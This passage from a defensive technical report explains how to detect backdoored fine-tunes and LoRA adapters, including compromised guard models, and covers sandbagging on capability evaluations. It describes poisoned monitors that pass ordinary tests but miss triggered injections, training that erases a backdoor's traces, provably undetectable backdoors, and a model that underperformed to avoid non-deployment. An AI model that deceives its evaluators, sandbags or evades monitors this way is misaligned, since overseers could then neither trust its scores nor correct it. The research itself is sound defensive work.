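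Another approach is to compare activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called the Activation Difference Lens, which runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. It subtracts the base model's middle-layer activations from the changed model's and averages the differences across samples at each of the first five tokens. If the training concentrated on one topic, the average tends to reflect that topic even though the web text is unrelated. One of the changed models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its activation difference decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

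The researchers tested the method on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have an unusual property so that researchers can test detection methods on a known case. An AI agent received the decoded words and text the model wrote while the researchers amplified the difference. It could also ask both models five questions. The agent identified the general aim of the training for 30 of the 33 models (91%), while an agent without the decoded material managed only 39%, even with 50 questions. This standard was fairly lenient, though, since recognising the topic of cakes was enough for a model trained on false facts about baking. The agent with the decoded material gave a detailed description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

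Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting that arises because every training example shares a topic. It faded when the training data was more varied. A benign adapter with one narrow purpose may therefore leave a clearer trace than a backdoor whose examples make up a small part of a large, mixed dataset. The method did not depend on having the exact base model. In tests on two models, the agent did about as well when the comparison used a version from before chat training.

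Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the outputs. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each token v after a text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = changed model's logit − base model's logit

Comparing the two models' logits can reveal a change that never shows up in what the changed model writes. If the logit for "chocolate" rises from 2 to 4 while the most likely token has a logit of 15, the model will almost never write "chocolate", but the comparison still shows the increase. Diff Mining lists the 100 tokens whose logits rise most at each position in ordinary text, then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear on. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, so each model processes only 30,000 tokens.

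Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mix of narrow and unrelated training data that Kocher and colleagues tried. They also ran Diff Mining on a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs and then to conceal them. The beliefs were about reward models, which grade answers during training. One was that recipes get higher grades if they include chocolate, and "chocolate" appeared near the top of Diff Mining's list of words. The list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs.

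The choice of text affected which beliefs the comparison revealed. Spanish or multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers. A defender should therefore include text like that which the model handles in real use. For the bank, that means customers' messages in every language they use.

### Decoding a direction from the middle of a model

In the example with three numbers, scoring B against the vocabulary worked because the adapter was on the last layer. Later layers can rotate, strengthen or mix whatever an earlier layer writes. The logit lens, a common decoding method, ignores this and treats a direction x from any layer as if it were the final state:

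scores = W_U norm(x)

W_U contains the stored lists of numbers for all tokens, and norm rescales x the same way the model rescales its final state. The logit lens is fast but unreliable in early layers.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, apply two newer lenses to the problem. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates how a small change at layer ℓ shifts the final state. Averaging over ordinary text gives one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer, and the formula becomes

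scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ x)

If the small guard model's adapter were on an earlier layer and the later layers swapped the first and third numbers, B = (0, 3, 4) would reach the end as (4, 3, 0). Ignoring the rescaling, its scores would be 3 for "safe", 4 for "fraud" and 7 for "Tuesday". The logit lens would still rank "safe" first, but a J-lens would correctly rank "Tuesday" first.

The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, tries to remove noise from this estimate. It sorts internal states into eight groups, computes a matrix for each group and combines the matrices. It gives more weight to matrices that reveal known intermediate steps, such as "heart" for the question "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" Fitting either lens takes a lot of computing but only has to be done once per base model. A hub could fit a lens for each popular model and reuse it on thousands of adapters.

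### Testing the methods on the same backdoors

The teams behind these methods tested them on different models and measured success differently, so their published figures don't show which works best. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all of them on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They planted five backdoors:

- a fixed hostile reply
- remarks about whales when a phrase appeared
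- the same remarks when a topic came up
- a negative view of one public figure
- compliance with harmful requests

They trained the last of these both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which made six models. They also trained a second version of each to leave no trace of the hidden behaviour on text without the trigger, for 12 settings in total.

For each backdoor, the table gives the best rank among 72,558 tokens reached by any of the words chosen to name the hidden behaviour. The rank for the ordinary version comes first, followed by the rank for the version trained to leave no trace. A rank of 1 is best.

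| Hidden behaviour | Weights, read through the J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Whales, after a phrase | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Whales, after a topic | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Negative view of a person | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
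| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |

The weight method put a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The choice of lens made a large difference. With the logit lens, the first whale backdoor ranked only 28th on the same weight changes. The Activation Difference Lens may do better in normal use, since this test left out the AI agent and the amplified text.

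Diff Mining did as well as the weight method on the fixed reply and the whale backdoors, until training removed the trace they left on ordinary text. That training targeted the words the test looked for, so a real auditor might still notice related words. Other disguises hid the first whale backdoor from the weight method, moving the highest-ranked whale word from rank 1 to rank 101 or lower, but Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. Neither method resisted both kinds of disguise. A defender should therefore compare both weights and outputs, although an attacker who combined the disguises might escape both comparisons.

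These tests used one model size and one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks mean little. Triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If an attacker added only a few poisoned examples to a large clean dataset, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the clean data, and the backdoor might not be among them.

### Telling a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning

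A word that seems to reveal a backdoor may instead come from the training prompts. To check this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. A word that ranks high for both the backdoored model and its control is evidence only that the model was fine-tuned on that material.

The weight method passed this check for the fixed reply, the whales and the public figure, where the highest-ranked chosen word came 730th or lower in the controls. It did much worse on harmful compliance. This backdoor works by removing refusals, so the chosen words were typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, the highest-ranked refusal word came first for the backdoored model and second for its control. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth for the fully fine-tuned control and only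 895th for the backdoored model.

The table therefore wrongly counts the two LoRA settings as detections. Without them, the weight method succeeded in nine of the ten remaining settings, all of which were full fine-tunes. This is still a good result, but it is weaker evidence about adapters than one would infer from "11 of 12".

Controls also matter when a defender searches for the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for tokens that match what the changed reading matrices respond to (A plays this reading role in a rank-one adapter). In four of the six ordinary backdoored models, the trigger or a word from its topic ranked first or second. But it also ranked in the top three for the matching controls, because they had been trained on the trigger equally often. A high-ranking token is therefore only a candidate, which the defender can test by adding it to ordinary prompts and comparing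 the answers with the adapter on and off.

### An AI reviewer with a written brief

A hub with thousands of uploads would need to automate the work of interpreting the decoded words, and Bulut tested whether an AI model could do it. A script summarised each weight change on one page, without running any text through the changed model. The page listed tokens along the strongest directions and the tokens that the last feed-forward part newly promoted at points relevant to six example tasks. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that the change did something relevant to security that nobody had asked for.

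The models under review wrote code. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored ones wrote code that sent web requests to a different internet address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the new address, the reviewer flagged none of the 47. Deleting the same number of other rows left 41 flagged, so the verdicts depended on the rows showing the new address.

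The reviewer did worse on changes that the page was not designed to show, flagging 6 of 15 models that secretly sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. All these models were also tiny, with 270 million weights. The script accounts for much of the reviewer's accuracy, since a simple rule applied to the same page had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for the AI reviewer. That difference could be due to chance.

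The reviewer also received a brief, a few sentences describing what the change should do. The brief matters because the same change may be an attack on one company and a legitimate order from another. For example, a company moving its services to a new address may want its coding model to use that address. Bulut had the reviewer judge the same 47 backdoored models under three briefs. The reviewer flagged 40 when the brief allowed no redirect, 1 when it allowed exactly this redirect, and 42 when it allowed a redirect to somewhere else.

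Weight diffing alone isn't enough to make this judgement. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that an honest model trained to talk about whales would produce much the same word lists as their whale backdoors. Without a brief, a reviewer also couldn't tell an authorised restriction from sabotage.

The bank's brief might read: "The adapter should make the guard better at recognising fraud in customers' messages. It should not change how the guard treats anything else, and no subject, name or phrase should make it more lenient." The bank should write this before looking at any results, so that it isn't tempted to explain away what it finds. It shouldn't copy the uploader's description, since the uploader may have tampered with the adapter. The wording should be specific, because a brief such as "improves performance" would allow almost any change.

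Bulut tested this approach only with briefs written for the experiment and assumed that they were correct. The supplier also controls the weights from which the script produces the page, and could perhaps use them to influence the AI reviewer. This possibility remains untested.

### What this means for adapters

Bulut repeated the test with LoRA adapters and with a second kind of page. A script produced this page by running the base model and the changed model on the six example tasks and their answers, then listing tokens that were at least twice as likely under the changed model. This required 12 short runs per adapter and no knowledge of the trigger.

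| Models reviewed | Flagged from the weight summary | Flagged from the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Matched clean full fine-tunes | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The weight summary failed largely because it covered the wrong part of the model. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the table for the last feed-forward part was empty. The other table listed the new address on only 7 of the 48 pages. A summary designed for adapters might do better, and Bulut doesn't claim that adapter weights are unreadable. CrowdStrike's scanner for LoRA models also decodes what each direction writes, then searches for a trigger in the models it flags.

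For now, a defender with an unmerged adapter should first compare the model's outputs with those of the base model, which can be recovered by switching the adapter off. This takes little compute and works whichever matrices the adapter changes. But it depends on a slight trace in ordinary text, and Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that training can remove that trace, so the defender should also decode the weights. If the adapter changes only reading matrices, finding nothing in the writing matrices is no evidence that it is safe.

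If the bank trains clean fraud adapters to calibrate its weight scan, it can use them as controls in this comparison too. Words such as "scam" and "refund" would probably appear for every adapter. A word that appeared only for the downloaded adapter would be worth investigating.

Guard models will probably be hard to check this way. A legitimate fraud adapter and a backdoored one both change how readily the guard answers "safe" or "fraud", differing only in when they do so. The hidden behaviour has no distinctive word associated with it, as with the harmful-compliance backdoor, where the LoRA control looked almost the same as the backdoored model. A decoded list might reveal the subject that makes the guard lenient, but the bank shouldn't count on this.

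### Proofs that some backdoors cannot feasibly be found

Better comparison methods can't reveal every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no test can find in a reasonable time. A defender with unlimited computing power could still find them.

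"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes a proof about a defender who can query a model but not look inside it. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, and the model misbehaves only if it does. To find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, the defender would have to forge a signature. The proof works for any original model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Diff Mining would not find such a backdoor, however much text the defender used. Someone who could read the weights might notice the added component.

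Another proof covers a defender who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks that rely on random numbers fixed before training. The attacker draws these numbers from a subtly altered distribution, then trains the network honestly. Telling the altered numbers from ordinary ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

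In 2024, Draguns and colleagues applied the idea to a transformer, the type of network that language models use. They built cryptographic checks into it so that even a defender with all the weights couldn't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. A defender might still recognise the unusual structure in the weights, so they did not claim that the backdoor was completely undetectable.

None of these proofs is about LoRA adapters. The signature check requires extra components, while an ordinary LoRA adapter can only make low-rank changes to matrices already in the base model, and it isn't clear whether such changes could implement the check. The proof for simple networks assumes that the defender has no earlier copy to compare with, but someone who has an adapter and a trusted base model can see every number that changed. In LoRA, the matrix A starts with random numbers, which an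 attacker could choose, but training then changes them, and the proof doesn't cover that.

A backdoor in an adapter may still go undetected, since a defender can see every changed number without understanding what the change does. The proofs rule out a general guarantee from testing outputs alone. They are less relevant to the backdoors that Bulut and Petrowitsch and colleagues studied, which came from ordinary training on poisoned examples and often left traces that a comparison could find.

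## Testing a safety monitor that depends on an adapter

Comparing weights or outputs may reveal little about a guard model, so a defender also has to test directly whether the guard still catches what it should. An easy test is to collect harmful messages and count how many the guard flags. However, a backdoored monitor can score the same as a clean one on this test, and a small test can miss a general loss of accuracy.

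### Monitors that come as adapters

Established companies already distribute safety monitors as adapters. NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 is a LoRA adapter for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It labels users' messages and a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe, and sorts the unsafe ones into 23 categories, such as fraud. Its Hugging Face page showed 1,563 downloads in a month. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describes the next version, which uses the same base model and covers nine languages. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, a monitor for keeping conversations on permitted topics, is an 83.9-megabyte adapter file.

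IBM's Granite Guardian monitors, which it describes as a family of models and LoRA adapters, judge whether text meets a given criterion, such as containing a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety restrictions). According to IBM Research's *Building AI more like software*, a set of adapters called the Guardian Library lets a model check its own inputs and outputs without a separate guard model. *LoRA-Guard* (2024) had proposed a similar design, in which the chat model and the monitor share one base model and the adapter is active only during monitoring. This saves memory, but any fault in the base model affects both the monitor and the model it watches.

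Individuals publish guard adapters too, such as *qwen2.5 7b input guard lora*, which detects jailbreaks. clallier advertises a score of 98.35% for *guardrails GLiNER2 lora*, compared with 75.47% for the base model. hfmlsoc's *ncii-guard-v02*, which flags requests to make sexual images of people without their consent, comes with its adapter already merged in.

### A backdoored detector that passed its test

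Lelle's test case for backdoored adapters was a monitor that detects prompt injections, text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The adapter runs on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and labels each message as an injection or as benign. Lelle trained some versions on clean public data and others on the same data with poisoned examples added. Poisoned examples made up less than 5% of the training data for the backdoored version described below.

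| Test | Clean adapter | Backdoored adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on the ordinary test | 111 of 116 | 111 of 116 |
| Injections caught | 55 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Injections caught with the trigger added | 59 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

On the ordinary test, the two adapters had identical scores. When the trigger phrase was added, the backdoored adapter missed every injection. The phrase itself can't explain the misses, because it made the clean adapter slightly more likely to flag inputs.

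Lelle also trained 30 adapters with slightly smaller amounts of poisoned data. Many had half-formed backdoors, which worked only some of the time and depended heavily on random choices during training. For each amount of poisoned data, ordinary accuracy still averaged between 94.5% and 96.8%. Half-formed backdoors are less useful to an attacker, but a defender could easily mistake their effects for ordinary errors.

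### Two statistics for an unknown trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try many phrases and check whether any makes the monitor fail. Lelle put each test phrase, called a probe, in front of all 60 injections and recorded the probe's attack rate, which is the share of injections that the adapter then labelled benign. The mean attack rate is the average over all probes, and the outlier gap is the highest attack rate minus that average.

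Three made-up adapters, each tested with five probes, show why a defender needs both statistics.

| Adapter | Attack rates | Mean attack rate | Outlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Narrow backdoor | 0.90, 0.02, 0.00, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Broad backdoor | 0.90, 0.80, 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The narrow backdoor stands out for its large gap, because one probe works far better than the rest. The broad backdoor responds to almost anything, so its gap is small but its mean is very high.

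Lelle calculated both statistics for the 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones, using three sets of probes. The last column shows how many poisoned adapters are caught at a threshold that flags no clean ones.

| Probes | AUC, outlier gap | AUC, mean attack rate | Poisoned adapters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either |
| 20, including phrases like the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either |
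| 15, none like the trigger | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 with the gap, 26 with the mean |

The defender doesn't need to guess the exact trigger, since probing with a similar phrase works just as well. Without a similar probe, the AUC falls to about 0.92, and all the missed adapters had half-formed backdoors. That figure may be optimistic, because with a different trigger and no similar probes, the outlier gap could not separate backdoored adapters from a clean one.

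The thresholds are also less certain than the perfect scores suggest. With no false alarms on only four clean adapters, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The threshold for the outlier gap was 0.025, and a single message out of 60 accounts for 0.017. A clean adapter that missed two injections after one probe and none after the other 19 would have a gap of 0.032, so Lelle's rule would flag it. In a later experiment with more probes, a clean adapter had a similar gap of 0.031.

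### What carried over to other models

Lelle repeated the study on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and on Llama 3.2 1B, from a different family. The larger Qwen model needed fewer poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, so a defender shouldn't assume that a bigger base model is safer. Across the two models, the original thresholds flagged all nine backdoored adapters that Lelle probed and neither of the two clean ones. This is good evidence that the method can detect backdoors on other models, but two more clean adapters add little information about false alarms.

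The same poisoned data produced different backdoors in the two model families. The small Qwen model's backdoor responded to phrases that shared a technical abbreviation with the trigger. The Llama model's responded to almost any phrase that began with the same ordinary word as the trigger. It also responded to a nonsense phrase Lelle had included as a harmless control, because the phrase began with the same letters. A defender therefore needs varied probes and shouldn't assume that the phrase with the highest attack rate is the trigger.

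Reducing the adapter's rank from 16 to 8 on the small Qwen model also cut the average attack rate from 100% to 53%, without harming ordinary accuracy. A bank that trains an adapter on public data could choose a low rank as a partial precaution, but a backdoor that works half the time would still let a lot of fraud through.

Lelle's weight statistic carried over badly. It measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are distributed over the model's matrices. For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter modifies, Lelle computed

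‖BA‖ / √(d_in × d_out)

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm, and dividing by the square root makes matrices of different sizes comparable. The statistic is the standard deviation of the 196 results. On the small Qwen model, it was higher for every poisoned adapter than for any clean one, including the half-formed backdoors that the probes had missed. It took less than a second to compute and didn't require running the model.

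The statistic's AUC was only 0.65 on the larger Qwen model, where the random numbers at the start of training affected it more than poisoning did. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' values on the small model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on the larger one. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model.

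On Llama, the original statistic was again little better than guessing, but four others perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. This is weak evidence because a useless statistic has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three poisoned adapters highest, and Lelle tried many statistics.

Measures of concentration did little better than chance even on the small Qwen model, although the detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues relies partly on concentration. The two studies used different backdoors and tasks, so both results may be right.

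Lelle also tested which part of the model carried the backdoor by replacing some of a backdoored adapter's internal results with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in four middle-to-late layers reduced the attack rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the output of the attention value matrix never reduced it below 47%. The test covered only one pair of adapters, but it suggests that a scan limited to query and value matrices could miss a backdoor.

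### AI judges and larger guard models

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned AI judges on partly poisoned data and tested them on a model whose answers always contained the trigger. When the attacker controlled all the training data, the judge's average score for the model rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used for comparison, scored the same answers at about 1.6. They mention a downloaded adapter as one way such a judge could reach its users.

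The judge's other scores did little to reveal the poisoning. On ordinary answers, it matched GPT-4o-mini's scores 42.5% of the time before poisoning and 45% afterwards. Poisoning was easier to detect in a judge that picked the better of two answers. After poisoning, that judge chose the attacker's model 95% of the time, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 79% to 54%.

Tong and colleagues then poisoned 10% of the training data for a guard model with about a billion weights. On triggered inputs, it labelled unsafe text as safe 83.9% of the time, though the paper also gives this figure as 82.9% in a table and 89% in the abstract. Its ordinary accuracy stayed at 92.7%. The table shows that the guard already made this mistake 45% of the time before poisoning. A guard can miss that much unsafe text and still have high accuracy if most of the test text is harmless. Testers should therefore also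 report recall, the share of harmful messages that the guard catches.

Averaging the weights of two poisoned judges, one that gave scores and one that picked winners, reduced the rate of triggered top scores from 94% to zero. This may be a useful repair, but a defender would still need to test the resulting judge.

Larger guards are vulnerable too. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that poisoning 1% of the training data made a guard with 12 billion weights miss up to 96% of harmful inputs that contained the trigger. In another experiment, they made it flag 98% of harmless questions about professional law.

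*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI judges, also covers a method that changes the judge's rubric, the written grading instructions, without changing its weights. Rubric changes that looked acceptable on standard benchmarks reduced the judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%. A tester should therefore use the exact rubric the judge will use in operation and protect it from later changes.

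### When a monitor becomes weaker at everything

A monitor can also lose accuracy on all inputs without a trigger or an attacker. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained adapters for three guard models on 2,000 harmless everyday instructions. One of the guard models, a Granite Guardian model, refused 85% of harmful prompts before this training. Afterwards it refused none and gave irrelevant, incoherent answers instead.

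The exact figures deserve little weight. Hossain and colleagues used only 20 harmful prompts and detected refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal words, although a guard's main job is to label text. WildGuard, another of the three guards, refused only 35% of the prompts before the extra training. The study is still a good reason to retest a guard after any fine-tuning, even on harmless data.

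A guard can also improve on the main measure while losing a label its operator needs. In *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*, Jha describes an adapter for Qwen3Guard, a guard model that labels messages safe, unsafe or controversial. The adapter raised recall from 71.5% to 79.3%, with almost no change in the false-positive rate. But the adapted model never used the label "controversial", which the base model had given to 122 of the 2,275 test items. Jha attributes this to training data that recorded safety only as yes or no. If an operator had set the system to let controversial messages through, that setting would no longer have any effect.

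### How many harmful examples a test needs

Lelle's clean adapter caught 55 of 60 injections, or about 92%. Suppose a defender wants to know whether another adapter catches only 85%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two recalls, the number of harmful examples needed for each adapter is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting one of this size. With recalls of 0.92 and 0.85, the result is 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.1275)/0.0049, or about 322. The table uses a slightly more exact formula, which gives 325.

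| Recall of the weaker adapter, compared with 92% | Harmful examples needed per adapter |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 3,210 |
| 85% | 325 |
| 75% | 74 |
| 60% | 27 |

With 60 harmful examples, the test would detect a fall in recall from 92% to 85% less than a quarter of the time. Recall would have to fall to about 73% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If a test of this size finds no significant difference, the guard may still be missing nearly twice as many harmful messages as before, 15% instead of 8%.

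Harmless examples don't count towards these totals. A test of 1,000 messages that includes only 60 harmful ones estimates recall no better than a test of those 60 alone. More examples also don't help detect a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The backdoored adapter in Lelle's study would probably have matched the clean one on 10,000 ordinary messages.

### A test procedure for the bank's guard

The hypothetical bank from the earlier sections should test its guard in the combination it plans to run, with the same template and settings. It should score the guard separately for each kind of fraud and each language, because an overall score can hide a failure on one subject. Twenty messages per subject would be enough to reveal a guard that misses all fraud on that subject. The bank should also include harmless messages on each subject, since a guard may flag customers for merely mentioning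 the subject. Finally, it should check that the guard still produces every label the system relies on.

Small losses in a single category are much harder to detect. With 23 categories, as in NVIDIA's monitor, telling 92% from 85% in each one would take 7,475 harmful examples per adapter. If the bank made 23 independent comparisons at the 5% level, at least one category would have a 69% chance of looking different by luck. A stricter threshold would reduce this risk but require about 630 examples per category. Retesting only the suspicious categories on new messages would take fewer examples. Results by category can also mislead, because the bank chooses the categories and a trigger may have nothing to do with a message's subject.

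The bank needs something to compare the scores with. It can train a reference adapter on messages that its staff have labelled, using the same base model and rank, and run both adapters on the same test messages. Suppose the reference alone catches 9% of all fraudulent messages and the downloaded adapter alone catches 2%. The difference in recall is again seven points, but the bank would need only about 175 messages to detect it, instead of 325 for each adapter. It needs fewer because both adapters are tested on the same messages, so differences in difficulty between two sets don't obscure the result.

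One reference adapter isn't enough, because training is partly random. Four of Lelle's adapters that had no working backdoor caught between 55 and 58 of the 60 injections. A reference can also have the same backdoor as the downloaded adapter, and similar scores, if the bank and the uploader both train on the same poisoned public data. The bank should therefore write its own training examples or check the source of any others it uses. It should also set a minimum recall in advance, in case fine-tuning weakens both the downloaded adapter and the references.

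The bank can look for triggers by repeating the test with each message in many contexts. It might add the names of payment services, quoted e-mails, reference numbers or text in another language, and vary their position. Testing 60 fraudulent messages in 200 contexts takes 12,000 runs per adapter, which is practical for a guard that answers in one word. The bank can then calculate the mean attack rate and the outlier gap.

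The bank shouldn't use Lelle's thresholds, because testing more contexts raises the outlier gap by chance. Suppose a clean guard randomly misses 2% of messages in every context. With 60 messages per context, it will miss about one on average, but it will probably miss at least five in the worst of 200 contexts. Five misses would give an outlier gap of about 0.06, more than twice Lelle's threshold. The bank should compare the gap with those of its reference adapters and retest the worst contexts on new messages. Passing the test is evidence only about contexts similar to those tested, and the test could easily miss a trigger that needs several elements together.

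The bank should also run the same messages with the adapter switched off and compare the two models' verdicts. In Jha's test, the model with the adapter caught 117 harmful items that the base model missed, but missed 19 that the base model caught. A person could read those 19 quickly and look for a common subject or phrase. Comparing the two models' word probabilities can also reveal a hidden change.

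Comparing the adapted monitor with its base model works best when the base model is itself a guard model. A general chat model needs instructions to do the job and may do it badly, so most disagreements could be legitimate improvements from the adapter. Agreement is little evidence against tampering if the test never included the trigger.

### Why two monitors may fail together

The bank can run a second monitor of different origin, both during testing and in operation. *BadJudge* shows how this can help, because GPT-4o-mini's score of 1.6 made the poisoned judge's 4.9 look clearly wrong. Unlike probing, this doesn't require the bank to guess the trigger. If a fraudster uses the trigger in a real message, the second monitor may flag what the first lets through. The bank can also watch the adapter's internal activations during operation.

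If two monitors each miss 8% of fraudulent messages for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, which is about six in 1,000. If they have exactly the same weaknesses, both will miss the same 80, and the second monitor catches nothing extra. Flagging every message that either monitor flags also increases false positives, to almost 4% of harmless messages if each monitor wrongly flags 2% and the errors are unrelated.

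Monitors with different names may share a base model. Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha* is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3Guard-4B, so a bank that used it alongside Qwen's own guard would be running largely the same weights twice. NVIDIA's monitor uses Llama 3.1 8B, and Hossain and colleagues note that Meta's Llama Guard 3 also comes from Llama 3.1. A backdoor or blind spot in a shared base model could survive in both monitors. When the monitor is an adapter on the chat model's own base, as in *LoRA-Guard*, text that misleads the chat model might also mislead the monitor.

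Monitors from the same supplier can share other weaknesses. The supplier may train both on the same data, and an intruder with one stolen password may be able to replace both files. Using different base models doesn't solve this. Lelle's poisoned data produced backdoors in both Qwen and Llama adapters. The backdoors responded to different parts of the trigger phrase, but the full phrase contained both parts. Two honest suppliers who train on the same poisoned public dataset could therefore sell monitors that fail on the same message.

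The bank should look for a second monitor with a different base model, supplier and training data. It can check for shared weaknesses by testing both monitors on the same fraudulent messages. Suppose one misses 80 of 1,000 and the other misses 100. If their errors were unrelated, about eight messages would get past both. An overlap of 40 would suggest that they share many weaknesses, although some of those messages could be hard for any monitor. A small overlap would be encouraging, but a trigger absent from all 1,000 messages could still get past both.

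## Checking that a low evaluation score reflects real ability

Although a monitor that scores badly on its test will probably never be used, a model that scores badly on a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make a biological weapon, may reach users sooner because the developer concludes that it needs fewer safeguards. An adapter can produce that low score without removing the ability.

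### Two ways to falsify the score

An adapter could hide the real ability of the model that the evaluator tests. If it does so only when the prompt looks like a test, the developer can release that model unchanged, and ordinary users will get its full ability. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model scores below its real ability on an evaluation, whether the model, its developer or someone else caused the low score.

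The evaluator could also test a different model from the one people later use. A developer might submit a model with an adapter that constantly weakens it, then remove the adapter before release. Or the developer might submit the base model alone and later add an adapter that teaches the ability the evaluator was looking for. The two models could also differ by accident, for example if one team submits a model for evaluation while another keeps updating its adapter.

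The developer has the most obvious motive to hide a model's abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares a company that hides them from auditors with Volkswagen, which hid the high emissions of its cars. An outside supplier might want its adapter to pass a customer's safety review. Someone who wants a dangerous model released might tamper with it before the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

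Sandbagging can also arise by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it. The developer would then report a low score in good faith.

### From instructed failure to password locks

Van der Weij and colleagues introduced the term "sandbagging" for AI evaluations. They showed that models could be prompted or fine-tuned to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical account of this research, notes that the prompt told the model to give wrong answers when right ones might reveal dangerous information. The prompted result therefore shows that a model can follow such an instruction, but not that it would underperform without one.

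*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes an experiment with a less direct prompt, in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower with this warning than without it, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reviewed its own recent test runs and reported no overt signs of sandbagging. But whether models sandbag unprompted matters less for adapters, because an attacker can train an adapter to cause it.

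Greenblatt and colleagues studied trained sandbagging with password-locked models, which they fine-tuned to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers used the password to check that the ability was still there. They could then measure how much of it an evaluator would recover without the password through elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability.

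Under one definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French dictionary is not. An evaluator therefore can't easily prove that an ability is absent, because there might always be a better prompt.

Fine-tuning on correct answers worked well for recovering hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single example often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on examples from one subject usually recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. Recovery was only partial when the examples came from a weaker model. This is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because evaluators may have no expert answers to train on.

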